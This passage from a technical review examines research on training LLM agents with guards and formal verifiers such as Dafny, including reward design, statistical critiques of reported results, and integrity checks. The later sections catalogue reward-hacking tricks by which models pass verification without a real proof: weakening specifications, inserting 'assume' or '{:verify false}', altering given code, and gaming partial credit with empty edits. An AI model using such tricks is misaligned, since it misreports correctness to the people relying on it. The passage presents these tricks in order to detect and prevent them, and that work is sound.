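$$W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and α is a fixed scale. They set r to 16 and α to 32. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, the two small matrices hold about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

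### Results on GSM-Symbolic

Banerjee and colleagues trained a language model on only one task, the maths word problems. They ran GRPO on Qwen3-8B for five passes over 50 of the 100 GSM-Symbolic problems in their set, with eight samples per problem, or about 2,000 sampled answers. Three of the others served as examples for the planner, the language model that writes the agent's program and prompts. That leaves 47 for testing, and all the reported percentages correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 47.

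| Setting | Correct (of 47) | Accuracy | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without a guard | 18 | 38.3% | 10.6% |
| CRANE | 21 | 44.7% | 2.1% |
| Guarded, no tuning | 25 | 53.2% | 0% |
| Guarded, tuned on conformance only | 26 | 55.3% | 0% |
| Guarded, tuned on task reward only | 29 | 61.7% | 0% |
| Guarded, tuned on both | 31 | 66.0% | 0% |

Tuning on both rewards raised the number of problems solved from 25 to 31. This may be a real improvement, but the evidence is weak. In the most favourable case, the tuned agent kept all 25 correct answers and added six. If tuning had no effect, six changes would all go in the same direction about 3% of the time. If the agent instead gained seven and lost one, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The planner also writes each new program after seeing the errors of the previous tuned agent, so the tuned and untuned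 runs may have ended with different programs and prompts.

The guard alone cannot explain the earlier increase from 18 to 25. Only five of the unguarded model's answers broke the grammar, so correcting all five would have raised the total to 23. At least two of the additional correct answers probably came from the planner's prompt, which lists the permitted operators and includes an instruction to use only the given variable names, or from luck in sampling.

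Banerjee and colleagues conclude from the ablations that the two rewards are complementary. Most of the gain came from the task reward, which led to four more solved problems by itself. The conformance reward led to one more by itself and two more when added to the task reward, too few to show that it helps. They don't report the share of samples that pass the guard before and after tuning, which would test this directly. They report that tuning cut the time per problem by about a tenth, as one would expect if the guard rejected fewer samples.

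The experiment also provides little evidence about training several calls. The paper's printed agent for this task has one call that writes an expression and three that repair any expression that doesn't parse. But the first call has a guard, so its output always parses and the repair calls never run. If the tuned agent had the same structure, only the first call was learning.

Another reason for caution is that the model wrote only about 64 tokens per problem, because it was prompted for the expression alone. It could have written out its reasoning first, since the guard checks only the extracted expression. Tuning may have partly made up for the missing reasoning, in which case a model that reasons first would gain less from tuning.

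Work on robots gives some reason to think the task reward could be enough. *FAITH* (2026) trains a policy through a safety filter with no safety term in the reward, so that safety and task performance don't conflict in the policy's updates. The worked example above has a mild form of that conflict, because its conformance term rewards wrong answers for being valid. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained with no knowledge of its filter can eventually perform as well, once filtered, as one trained to account for the constraints. But that result holds in the limit of long training, and 2,000 samples are far from that limit, so a conformance reward could still speed up learning.

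### Fallback rates and the tasks without training

For the formula task, Banerjee and colleagues tuned small neural networks for 40 steps with Adam, a standard gradient method, instead of reinforcement learning. The combined objective cannot apply to this task exactly as written, because the reward is minus an error and a negative number has no real logarithm. The tuned programs fitted the data better than PySR's formulas, with an average normalised error of 0.059 against 0.311 at the lower noise level and 0.088 against 0.122 at the higher one. These averages cover only the problems on which PySR's formulas satisfied the known bounds, at most 13 of the 35. Banerjee and colleagues report no comparison with untuned networks, so the contribution of training is unknown.

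The other two tasks involved no fine-tuning. The Dafny agent calls Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights are not public, and the customer-service conversations were too long to fine-tune on affordably. The gains on these tasks come from the agent's program, its prompts and the guard's retries, so they provide no evidence about reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Language model trained? | Fallback supplied the output | Success of the fallback alone | Gain over the best baseline (points) | Gain without fallback cases (points) |
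|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | No | 5.1% | 5.1% | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| DafnyBench | No | 7.9% | 29.3% | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| Customer service, retail | No | 15.6% | 5.2% | 11.4 | 10.6 |
| Customer service, airline | No | 21.6% | 5.4% | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| GSM-Symbolic | Yes | 2.1% | 0.0% | 21.3 | 21.3 |

The fallback is a poor substitute for the model on every benchmark. It scores as high as 29.3% on DafnyBench because returning the program unchanged counts as a success if the program already verifies. Most of the agents' advantage remains when Banerjee and colleagues exclude the cases that ended in the fallback.

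The low rate on GSM-Symbolic does not show that training helped, because the table has no rate for the untuned agent and a grammar for short expressions is an easy contract to meet. The airline conversations would be a better test. More than a fifth of them ended in the fallback, which hands the customer to a human, so conformance tuning would have had much more room to help.

A guard can also reduce its use of the fallback without any training, by adding the failed parts of the contract to the next prompt when it rejects a sample. Banerjee and colleagues compared this with drawing each new sample without feedback, though only on HumanEvalDafny. With feedback, the fallback rate fell from 9.1% to 5.1%, and the share of successful programs rose from 88.8% to 97.0%. The 4-point drop in fallbacks can explain at most half of the 8.2-point improvement. The rest must come from better programs among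 those that passed, or from chance. Feedback lengthens the prompt at each retry, whereas conformance tuning needs most of its computation up front and works only with models whose weights the designer can change.

### When a guard cannot lower the reward

A guard could in principle make an agent worse at its task by replacing useful outputs with compliant but useless ones. Banerjee and colleagues prove a theorem that rules this out under three conditions:

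- For the same input, every compliant output earns more task reward than every violating output.
- A program can evaluate the contract on any finished output.
- A fallback exists that provably meets the specification.

Under these conditions, for any model with any weights, there is a guarded program that meets the specification and earns at least as much total reward on the training set. If the raw model violates the specification on any training input, the guarded program earns strictly more. One such program is the model inside a guard whose contract is the whole specification. The guard returns the model's output when it complies, which leaves the reward unchanged, and otherwise returns a compliant output, which earns more by the first condition. Summing the rewards over the training set proves both claims.

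The theorem depends almost entirely on its first condition, which is stronger than it looks. Banerjee and colleagues state that their Dafny task satisfies the theorem's conditions. The task's reward is 1 for a program that verifies and is unchanged apart from annotations, and 0 otherwise. An altered program therefore earns the same reward as an unchanged program that fails to verify. Because of this tie, the theorem's argument shows that the guard does no harm, but not that it gives a strict improvement.

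The theorem fails if the reward depends on verification alone, because the guard could then lower the score. In a plain call on HumanEvalDafny, 76.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's outputs verified, but only 73.7% both verified and left the program intact. The other 3.1% would earn full reward for altered programs, and a guard that replaced them with the original, unannotated programs would lower the score. That loss is desirable, because those outputs would have been rewarded for cheating.

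The formula task breaks the condition too. At x = 1 the formula must be at least 1, and the true value is about 1.109. The reward measures closeness to the true value, so an output of 0.99, which violates the bound, gets a higher reward than an output of 5, which satisfies it.

A second theorem gives a lower bound on the guarded agent's average task reward. It drops the first condition and requires only the other two. If A is the best average value of the combined score that training has reached, the average task reward is at least

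$$\frac{e^{A}}{\lambda}$$

The bound is weak for rewards that are either 0 or 1, because the logarithm gives each failure a large penalty. Suppose an agent solves 40 of 50 training problems, with one sample per problem and perfect conformance, and let λ = 1 and η = 10⁻⁶. Then A is 0.2 × log(10⁻⁶), or about −2.76, and the bound is about 0.06, although the actual average is 0.8. Both theorems apply only to reward on the training set, so they don't predict accuracy on new problems.

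### Using the tuned model without its guard

The proof of zero violations applies only to the guarded program. Fine-tuning makes the language model break the contract less often, but the model can still break it. On GSM-Symbolic, all five samples from the tuned model failed the check on one problem out of 47, which gives the fallback rate of 2.1%. Without the guard, the user would have received a malformed expression for that problem.

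Training behind a guard can make a model perform worse without the guard if the reward never penalizes the violations the guard removes. *Safety Filtering While Training* warns that a controller may come to depend on its filter and perform poorly without it, though this doesn't matter if the filter stays on in deployment. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter for its robot policies in training and deployment, and describes this as critical because the policies learn to avoid needless corrections by that particular filter.

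If the designer intends to remove the filter, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes fading it out. The probability that the filter acts falls during training, so the agent increasingly receives the penalty for its own forbidden actions. This suits cases where a forbidden action is undesirable but not dangerous. A conformance reward can similarly teach a language model to avoid forbidden outputs with the guard still on, because the reward scores the samples that the guard rejects.

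With either method, the guard is still needed wherever the contract must always hold. If a team shares a tuned LoRA adapter without the check and the fallback, the recipients get a model with no guarantee, even if all its test outputs met the contract.

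## Using the verifier's result as the reward

A verifier used as a guard needs a fallback for when a program fails verification. There usually isn't one when the task is to write a program and prove that it meets a given specification, because the user is asking for a proved program. The verifier's result can still serve as the reward during training, so that the model writes more programs that verify.

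### Groups in which every attempt fails

When a model rarely succeeds, most groups of samples scored with a pass-or-fail reward contain only failures. For example, if each sample has a 1% chance of verifying, the chance that none verifies in a group of eight is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. *ExTra* (2026) proves that a group whose rewards are all equal contributes no gradient from the reward. The only gradient that can remain comes from a KL penalty, which some training runs add to keep the model close to its starting point.

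When exactly one of the eight verifies, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. In general, if k of K samples verify, the advantages are

$$\hat A_{\text{verified}}=\sqrt{\frac{K-k}{k}},\qquad \hat A_{\text{failed}}=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{K-k}}$$

A rare success has a large effect on the update, but *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) argues that updates based on few successes are noisy. GRPO gives every token in a sample the same advantage, so with a single success it reinforces the program's variable names and comments as strongly as the invariant that let the proof succeed.

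Prompts that are too easy cause the same problem as prompts that are too hard. Tan gives the probability that a group contains both outcomes, if each sample verifies independently with probability p:

$$1-p^K-(1-p)^K$$

If p is the chance that a single attempt passes the verifier, the chance that a group of eight attempts includes both passes and failures is 8% at p = 1%, 57% at p = 10%, 99% at p = 50% and 8% again at p = 99%. Most of the learning therefore comes from prompts that the current model solves only some of the time.

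*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that checkpoints performed worse when they failed every attempt on a larger share of problems (r = −0.86). Part of this correlation is almost automatic, since a weaker model fails more problems outright, so it doesn't measure how much performance is lost because those problems provide no gradient.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends logging the share of groups whose samples all get the same reward, starting from the first training step. Its two remedies are a reward with more than two values and an algorithm that discards these groups. Discarding them avoids a wasted update, but the model has already written the samples and the verifier has already checked them. Of the two remedies, only a reward with more values can let the model learn from a group of failures.

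### Partial credit for programs that compile

Yan and colleagues had already used GRPO with Dafny's verification results to train models to write specifications for existing code. In his thesis, Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to write the code itself. The problems came from a Dafny translation of APPS, a collection of programming exercises. He used 618 for training and held out 265. Each prompt contained a description, a specification and an empty method body.

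A program earned 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. It also earned 0 if it changed the contract or used certain commands that switch off verification. Tan removed the KL penalty and adopted DAPO, which makes four changes to GRPO:

- It drops groups in which every sample has the same reward.
- It averages the loss over all tokens at once, so that a token in a long answer counts as much as one in a short answer.
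- It raises the upper clipping limit. In Tan's runs, a token in a good sample could become 28% more probable before the clip applied, while the lower limit stayed at 20%.
- It penalizes answers that come close to the length limit.

The partial credit gives the model something to learn from when no program verifies, but GRPO rescales it. Suppose three of eight programs compile and none verify, so the rewards are three 0.1s and five 0s. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the factor of 0.1. The three that compile get an advantage of +1.29 and the other five get −0.77, the same as if the three had verified, so the model is trained to compile as strongly as it would have been trained to verify.

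Training ran for 500 steps and made about 200,000 calls to Dafny. The average reward on the held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581 at step 430, then fell to 0.539. By then the reward on the training problems was 0.752, which suggests overfitting. The 0.581 includes partial credit for programs that compiled but did not verify, so the share that verified was between 53.4% (if all the others compiled) and 58.1% (if none did).

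Some of the model's answers passed the verifier without solving the exercise. Tan inspected the model's logged answers to five held-out problems. In one, the postcondition only required the result to be non-negative, and the model returned 0. In another, the specification included a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Five problems are too few to show how much of the gain came from such shortcuts.

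Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the 2,334 Dafny tasks in the Vericoding benchmark for difficulty, for how faithfully the specification matched the description, and for how much of the solution it revealed. Filtering on these ratings left 1,149 tasks. With the same 7B model, the held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. The training reward fell too, so overfitting doesn't explain the decline. A model could get a reward of 0.097 if nearly all its programs compiled but none verified.

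A third experiment used a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and allowed up to four attempts per problem. After a failure, the model saw its last program and Dafny's error messages. Success on attempt t earned 0.75^(t−1), so an early success earned more than a late one. The share of held-out problems verified within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. (The thesis's abstract describes an improvement from 9.7% to 31.1%, but the 9.7% is the final average reward of the 7B model, so the comparison mixes two systems and two measures.)

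The larger model got better at first attempts but hardly learned to repair its programs. Of 320 logged held-out episodes, 87 verified on the first attempt and only 3 after a failed one. In more than half of the logged training episodes that began with a failure, the model later resorted to empty or nearly empty edits. The reward may be part of the cause, because an empty method body that compiles earns 0.1, the same as a program that needs only one more invariant to verify.

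### Scoring the share of obligations proved

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops a reward that separates these two cases. When verification fails, Dafny's error messages identify the proof obligations it could not prove. Ma and colleagues use these messages to measure how much of the proof a program completes.

The model trains on two tasks. In *annotation repair*, it receives a correct program without its proof annotations and must supply them. In *code generation*, it receives only the specification and must write both the code and the annotations. The model can take up to 20 turns, in which it may run the verifier, execute the program or submit an answer, and only its best submission counts.

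The reward sorts obligations into five categories, with weights that depend on the task.

| Category | Weight in code generation | Weight in annotation repair |
|---|---|---|
| Postconditions | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Preconditions at each call | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Safety, such as array bounds | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Loop invariants | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Termination | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Let N_c be the number of obligations that the task sets in category c, and let e_c be the number of failures in that category for the submitted program. The *obligation ratio* is

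$$\Omega=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{c} w_c\,\max\Big(0,\ 1-\frac{e_c}{N_c}\Big),\qquad W=\sum_{c} w_c$$

where w_c is the weight of category c, and both sums cover only the categories in which the task sets at least one obligation.

A program that doesn't compile produces no list of failed obligations, so it gets a ratio of 0.

Ma and colleagues fix the counts N_c before the model starts. If the denominator came from the submitted program, a model could improve its ratio by adding easy obligations. For example, adding 19 copies of `invariant true` to a program with one unproved postcondition would raise its unweighted share of proved obligations to 95%. The unequal weights address a similar problem. With equal weights in code generation, a program with trivial invariants and no proof of the postcondition scored about as well as one that proved the postcondition for a simple case.

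Annotation repair also uses a further set of fixed obligations, called *hidden probes*, taken from the annotations in a reference proof that is hidden from the model. The training system inserts each probe into the submitted program as an assertion and checks whether the model's own annotations are strong enough to prove it. It does not insert probes as loop invariants, because Dafny may assume a loop's invariants while checking that an iteration preserves them, so a probe would help to prove itself. Ma and colleagues also drop every probe that Dafny can prove without any annotations. Most DafnyBench programs then have no probes left, so the probes mainly affect the harder programs.

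A submission scores Ω, plus 2 if the program verifies, minus penalties for changing the specification or assuming what must be proved. Without penalties, a partial proof therefore scores between 0 and 1, and a complete one between 2 and 3. A valid proof that differs from the reference may fail some probes, but it still scores at least 2.

One episode in Ma and colleagues' paper shows how the ratio works. The method must return true if and only if a key occurs exactly once in an array, and its loop keeps a running count in `keyCount`. The log doesn't list the values of N_c, but assuming one postcondition and two loop-invariant obligations (the log records two probes) reproduces every score.

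| Attempt | Change | Failures reported | Ω | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claims that `keyCount` never exceeds 1 | One invariant, one postcondition | (0.5 × 0 + 1 × 0.5) / 1.5 = 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | Replaces this with `b == (keyCount == 1)`, where `b` is the result | One postcondition | (0.5 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 1.5 = 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Asserts after the loop that `keyCount` is the count for the whole array | One assertion | (0.5 × 1 + 1 × 1) / 1.5 = 1.00 | 1.00 |
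| 4 | Asserts that the loop has covered the whole array | None | 1.00 | 3.00 |

A pass-or-fail reward would give the first three attempts the same score.

The third attempt also exposes a weakness in the reward. After Dafny checks an assertion, it assumes the assertion is true from then on, even if the check failed. Here, Dafny proved the postcondition from an assertion it had failed to prove. That failure did not lower the ratio, because the assertion was not one of the obligations fixed in advance. A program that asserts something false just before it returns could presumably get a high ratio in the same way. It would still miss the bonus, so it would earn less than a real proof, but it could mislead the model on problems where no attempt verifies.

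The next table shows how the scores affect GRPO in a group of four episodes, the group size Ma and colleagues used for their smaller models.

| Scores in the group | Advantages from pass or fail | Advantages from the graded score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67, 0.67 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1.51, −0.30, +0.90, +0.90 |
| 0.33, 0.67, 0.67, 3.00 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 | −0.78, −0.47, −0.47, +1.72 |

Once a group contains a verified program, the two rewards have nearly the same effect. The graded score matters mainly when every attempt fails.

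For code generation, Ma and colleagues add a second model, the *proof specialist*, which they train on annotation repair and then freeze. Whenever the main model submits a program, the specialist replaces the annotations with its own, and the higher of the two scores counts for the episode. A correct program with a poor proof can therefore still earn the bonus, and a bad suggestion from the specialist never lowers the reward.

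### Results on DafnyBench

The main experiments used groups of eight episodes and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters. This table gives the share of held-out DafnyBench problems whose final program verified and passed the integrity checks.

| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
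| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Obligation-based reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

The held-out set has 129 problems for annotation repair and 124 for code generation. In annotation repair, the model trained with the obligation-based reward solved two more problems than the one trained with the pass-or-fail reward, which is too few to be evidence of a difference. In code generation, the model trained with the obligation-based reward solved 116 problems, compared with 88 for the pass-or-fail reward. That gap is far too large to be due to the choice of test problems, but each figure comes from a single training run, so it is unclear how much of the gap would reappear in a second run.

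Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to groups in which every episode fails. This may be right, but only if the problems vary widely in difficulty, with many that the model almost always solves and others that it almost never solves. The untrained model already solved 66.1% of the code-generation problems, and if every problem had that success rate, 96% of groups of eight would contain both successes and failures. They don't report the share of groups with equal rewards, which would test the explanation. The untrained model was also about equally good at annotation repair, where the pass-or-fail reward did almost as well. The specialist may also have contributed to the gap, since the pass-or-fail run used one trained with the pass-or-fail reward.

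Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse at both tasks. It trained the model to produce a finished proof in a single turn, with no practice in responding to errors. The reinforcement-learning runs trained the model on its own failed attempts. In code generation, the share of episodes that recovered after a failed first submission rose from 38% early in training to 54% late, so Ma and colleagues' model learned to repair programs, unlike Tan's. Its input also included the whole conversation, whereas Tan's model was given only its latest failure.

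Removing the specialist from an otherwise identical run lowered the result from 93.5% to 88.7%, a difference of six programs. With models of 1.7 billion parameters, the specialist was too weak to help. The four smaller models gained only 8 to 13 points in code generation, compared with 27 for the 35B model, and none exceeded 54%.

Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model without this training, solved 97.6% of the code-generation problems and 95.4% of the annotation-repair problems in the same environment. The trained 35B model came close on code generation but was well behind on annotation repair, so proof-writing remained its weak point.

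### SWE-Proof and transfer to other verifiers

Ma and colleagues also trained the 35B model on SWE-Proof, a benchmark based on real issues in Python projects. For each issue, the model works on a Python program that captures the behaviour a fix requires, and Nagini, a verifier for Python, checks it. The model's success rate rose from 3.1% to 68.8% on annotation repair and from 56.3% to 100% on code generation. The annotation repair result is the better evidence for partial credit, because the untrained model almost never succeeded at that task, but there was no run with a pass-or-fail reward on SWE-Proof to compare it with.

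The size of these tests is uncertain. Ma and colleagues report held-out sets of 58 problems for annotation repair and 109 for code generation. But no whole number of problems out of 58 gives 3.1% or 68.8%, and none out of 109 gives 56.3%. All three percentages are consistent with a test of 32 problems. If the tests were that small, the 100% result is based on much less evidence than the reported sizes suggest.

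The model trained on Dafny was tested on problems in Verus, a verifier for Rust, to see whether the skill carries over to other languages. Its code generation score rose from 17.2% to 36.6%, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.003). Its annotation repair score rose only from 9.5% to 13.1%, or from 8 to 11 of 84 problems, which could easily be chance (p = 0.46). On new Dafny problems, its code generation score rose from 67.9% to 92.4%.

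Part of the improvement came from learning to use the environment. Before training, the model submitted nothing in 2% to 13% of episodes on these new benchmarks, and after training it always submitted something. This can't explain all of the gain in Verus code generation, because the untrained model failed to submit in only 2.2% of those episodes. The trained model still had great difficulty with the unfamiliar language. About 70% of its turns in that task contained no action the environment could read, up from 51% before training.

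### Choosing a checkpoint on the test set

Ma and colleagues evaluated the model on the held-out problems every five steps and reported the best checkpoint's score on those same problems. The runs with the 35B model lasted 110 to 185 steps, so each figure is the highest of roughly 20 to 40 results. Choosing the highest favours results that are high by luck.

If the true success rate stayed at 90% and every evaluation used a fresh set of 124 problems, the results would have a standard deviation of 2.7 points, and the best of 25 would be about 5 points above the true rate on average. The actual bias is probably smaller, because all the evaluations use the same problems and neighbouring checkpoints behave alike. The paper reports every evaluation for one of its repository-repair experiments, in which the success rate started at 62.4%, peaked at 68.8% and finished at 63.3%.

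The untrained model had only one evaluation, so the selection inflates the reported gains from training. This matters less for the comparison between rewards, since the checkpoint was chosen the same way for each. A bias of a few points could not produce the 22-point gap in code generation, but it could account for much of the specialist's 4.8 points. The usual remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of problems and report its result on another.

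### Verifier cost and correct programs that time out

Running Dafny inside the training loop was practical. A training step for the 35B model took about an hour on 32 A100 processors. Updating the weights took just over half of that time, and writing the programs took about a third. All the scoring, including verification, fit into the remainder because Dafny could check some programs while the model was still writing others. A full run took about a week, or roughly 3,500 to 5,900 processor-hours.

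To limit verification time, Ma and colleagues stopped Dafny after 30 seconds and Nagini after 90. They counted every timeout as a failure, even if the program was correct, and don't report how many correct programs timed out.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, analyse the effect of such errors. They studied checkers for maths answers, and they cite an earlier analysis in which over 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were in fact correct. In their model, the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ₀ and rejects a correct one with probability ρ₁. If R* is the true reward (0 or 1) and R̃ is the reward that the checker gives, then

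$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R\mid R^*]=(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,R^*+\rho_0$$

On average, the verifier's errors scale the true reward by one constant and shift it by another. As long as the rates at which it accepts incorrect programs and rejects correct ones (ρ₀ and ρ₁) sum to less than 1, correct programs still get a higher average reward than incorrect ones, so training moves in the right direction but with a weaker signal. For example, if a model writes a correct program 2% of the time, and the verifier rejects 30% of correct programs but accepts no incorrect ones, the share of groups of eight with at least one rewarded program falls from 15% to 11%.

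This analysis assumes that errors are equally likely for every correct answer. But Dafny's timeouts tend to affect particular kinds of program, such as those that rely on non-linear arithmetic, and a program that times out once will often do so again. Training will then steer the model away from those kinds of program, even where they are the natural solution. If "correct" means what the author wanted, a weak specification also causes systematic errors, because it accepts wrong programs that a model can learn to produce, as happened in Tan's first experiment.

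Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. One estimates the true reward as (R̃ − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁). GRPO's usual normalization removes any constant shift or scale and would cancel this correction, so they use the corrected reward in place of the advantage. The other correction needs only the false-rejection rate, ρ₁, and gives accepted answers a weight of ρ₁ and rejected answers a weight of ρ₁ − 1. With ρ₁ = 0.2, these weights are +0.2 and −0.8. A correct answer then has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, so false rejections no longer push the model away from correct answers on average. They report that both corrections improved on uncorrected training in maths.

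To estimate ρ₁, a small language model re-examines a random sample of rejected answers. For Dafny, a designer could instead re-run a random sample of the timed-out programs with a much longer time limit. This would miss correct programs that Dafny can't prove at all, but it wouldn't accept a program that breaks its specification.

### Verifiable constraints in music

Partial credit is also useful outside programming. Liu and Tang (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?*, trained a language model to write tunes in a text notation. Each prompt sets up to four constraints, such as a key, a number of bars or a maximum leap between notes, and a program checks each one on the finished tune. The program checks only a single output, so it needs no proof about all inputs.

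Their reward first gives 0 to any text that is not a valid tune. Otherwise, with k constraints, the reward is

$$0.7\times\frac{\text{constraints met}}{k}+0.3\times\mathbf{1}[\text{all met}]$$

except that the constraint on a tune's overall form can itself earn partial credit. A valid tune that meets three of four simple constraints earns 0.525, and one that meets all four earns 1. Without the validity check, a fragment that met two of the four would earn 0.35 without being a tune at all.

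Liu and Tang compared the graded reward with a pass-or-fail reward, using the same 4-billion-parameter model and the same amount of training. In the first 50 updates with the pass-or-fail reward, every output in 55% of groups received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from those groups. Training with the pass-or-fail reward still raised the share of test prompts with every constraint met from 6.8% to 54.5%, while the graded reward raised it to 58.0%. The graded reward's advantage was largest on a set of prompts with four constraints, where it reached 57.5%, compared with 46.9% for the pass-or-fail reward.

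Losing more than half of the groups early in training therefore lowered the overall result by only a few points. This suggests that missing gradients do much less harm when the model learns enough from the remaining groups to succeed on harder prompts later. A designer who finds many groups with equal rewards should check whether the number of such groups falls during training before building a more complicated reward.

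### Rejecting unverified programs after training

No reward design guarantees that the model's next output will meet its specification. Even the better of these music models broke at least one constraint on 42% of the test prompts, and Ma and colleagues' best Dafny agent failed to produce a verified program for 8 of 124 code-generation problems.

Even after training, guaranteeing that a returned program meets its specification requires a filter that rejects every program that fails verification, changes the specification or assumes part of the proof. On the DafnyBench code-generation problems, such a filter would have returned no program for 34% of problems before training and 6.5% afterwards.

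## Rejecting programs that pass without a real proof

Dafny doesn't compare the file it receives with the task in the prompt, so a model can get the result "verified" by submitting something easier to prove. A filter or reward that uses Dafny's result therefore needs a further check that the submission still contains the original task and that Dafny proved all of it.

### Changed specifications, assumed proofs and altered code

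Take the contract of `SumTo` from the first section:

```dafny
method SumTo(n: int) returns (total: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures total == n * (n + 1) / 2
```

Suppose a model has to prove that the original loop meets this contract. All three submissions below pass the verifier without doing so.

| What the model changed | Contract after the change | Body after the change | Why Dafny accepts it |
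|---|---|---|---|
| The specification | `requires n == 0`, with the same postcondition | `total := 0;` | The only permitted input is 0, and its sum is 0 |
| The proof | Same as before | `total := 0;` then `assume total == n * (n + 1) / 2;` | Dafny takes an assumed statement as true without proving it |
| The given code | Same as before | `total := n * (n + 1) / 2;` in place of the loop | The formula meets the postcondition directly |

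A model can also weaken the specification's postcondition, for example from `ensures sorted(a)` to `ensures true`. It can avoid a proof without writing `assume` by declaring a lemma with no proof or by adding the attribute `{:verify false}`, which tells Dafny to skip verifying part of the program.

Unlike the other two submissions, the one with altered code has a genuine proof, but the proof is about a different program. If the task included writing the code, the formula would be a good answer. In annotation repair, though, the user wants to know whether the existing loop is correct, and a proof about the formula doesn't help with that.

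Alterations can be much smaller than this. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) gives an example in which a loop starts with `b := a+1`. Since `b` can then start at n + 1, the obvious invariant, a ≤ b ≤ n, may be false on entry, and a correct proof has to allow for this. The model changed the line to `b := a`. The invariant now holds on entry, but the loop also processes the element at position `a`, which the original skips.

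Tan counts a program as a *raw success* if it verifies, and as a *strict success* if the model also preserved the specification and used no forbidden constructs. The *hack rate* is the share of raw successes that are not strict successes. Tan's tasks ask the model to write the code, so his definition doesn't require the model to leave existing code unchanged, but an annotation task would need that condition too. The average reward of 0.581 in his first experiment includes partial credit, so it is not a raw or strict success rate.

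### How training spreads a rare false pass

A low hack rate is easy to miss in a few samples, and it may rise during training. Tan's first experiment drew up to 128 samples per step. If 1% of them were false passes, the model would produce about one per step, or several hundred over the 500 steps, even if that rate never rose. If the reward is raw success, a false pass in a group of eight where the other seven samples fail gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a real proof would get.

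Training also favors false passes over real proofs, because the same trick works on many problems. An invariant that proves one loop is usually useless for another, but a weakened specification verifies reliably and an unchecked assumption verifies unconditionally, as Ma and colleagues point out. Updates from different problems would therefore all push the model towards writing the same few lines. Once every sample in a group passes this way, the group contributes no gradient, so the reward does nothing to correct the behavior.

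### Comparing programs after removing the annotations

In annotation repair, the model has to add invariants, so a checker can't require the program text to stay the same. If the checker instead requires only that every original line appear in the original order, a model could leave the loop in `SumTo` untouched and add `total := n * (n + 1) / 2;` after it. The method would then verify without any invariants, because the added line overwrites whatever the loop computed.

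The checker in *DafnyPro* uses Dafny's own parser to turn a program into a syntax tree, which records whether each piece is an assignment, an invariant, a loop and so on. The checker removes the annotations and requires the rest to be identical to the original program. In the `SumTo` example, the extra assignment would remain, so the checker would reject the submission. After a rejection, the system goes straight to the next attempt, up to a limit of ten. *SEVerA* uses the same kind of comparison as the hard constraint for its annotation task.

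DafnyPro says that the ad hoc checks used with DafnyBench missed corner cases, but it gives no rate. It also shows errors in the text processing that DafnyBench used to create its tasks by removing annotations from complete programs. In one program, an invariant ran over three lines and the removal method deleted only the first, leaving a fragment that didn't compile. Of the 782 tasks, 70 had compilation errors. Repairing them with the parser-based tool raised the share of programs verified by 3.6 to 4.0 percentage points, depending on the model.

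A comparison of syntax trees rejects harmless rewrites, such as turning a `for` loop into an equivalent `while` loop, because it compares structure and not behaviour. That seems acceptable, since proving that two programs behave the same can be as hard as the original task. The comparison can also miss an added `assume` statement. Such a statement doesn't change what the program computes, so a tool that removed it along with the genuine annotations would find no difference. The checker therefore has to forbid `assume` statements separately.

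### The integrity audit

Ma and colleagues run an integrity audit on every submission before scoring it. The audit checks the specification and the proof, and in annotation repair it also rejects changes to the given code.

The specification check extracts the signatures, preconditions, postconditions and termination measures from the submission, along with the types they mention, and requires them to match the original. It compares the parsed content of each clause, so the model may reformat the file, edit comments or reorder independent clauses, but may not add, drop, weaken or strengthen a clause. The model may add assertions inside a method because they are part of the proof, but not preconditions, because they narrow the task.

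This check may have a gap in code generation, because a contract's meaning depends on the bodies of any helper functions it uses. For example, if the postcondition of `SumTo` were `total == Triangle(n)`, a model that could write the body of `Triangle` could define it as 0 for every n and then return 0, leaving every clause of the contract unchanged. The main text of Ma and colleagues' paper says that they remove the bodies of methods, constructors and lemmas for this task, but an appendix adds functions to the list. If that includes functions used in contracts, the check as described would not detect a false definition. A designer can prevent the model from changing the body of any function that the specification uses.

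The proof check searches the submission for three kinds of construct:

- unchecked assumptions
- axioms, and lemmas or other declarations with no proof
- attributes that exclude part of the program from verification

It ignores comments and text strings, and it allows any such construct already in the program supplied with the task. Those constructs become part of the trusted base. For example, the programs in SWE-Proof declare an average of 0.5 axioms each.

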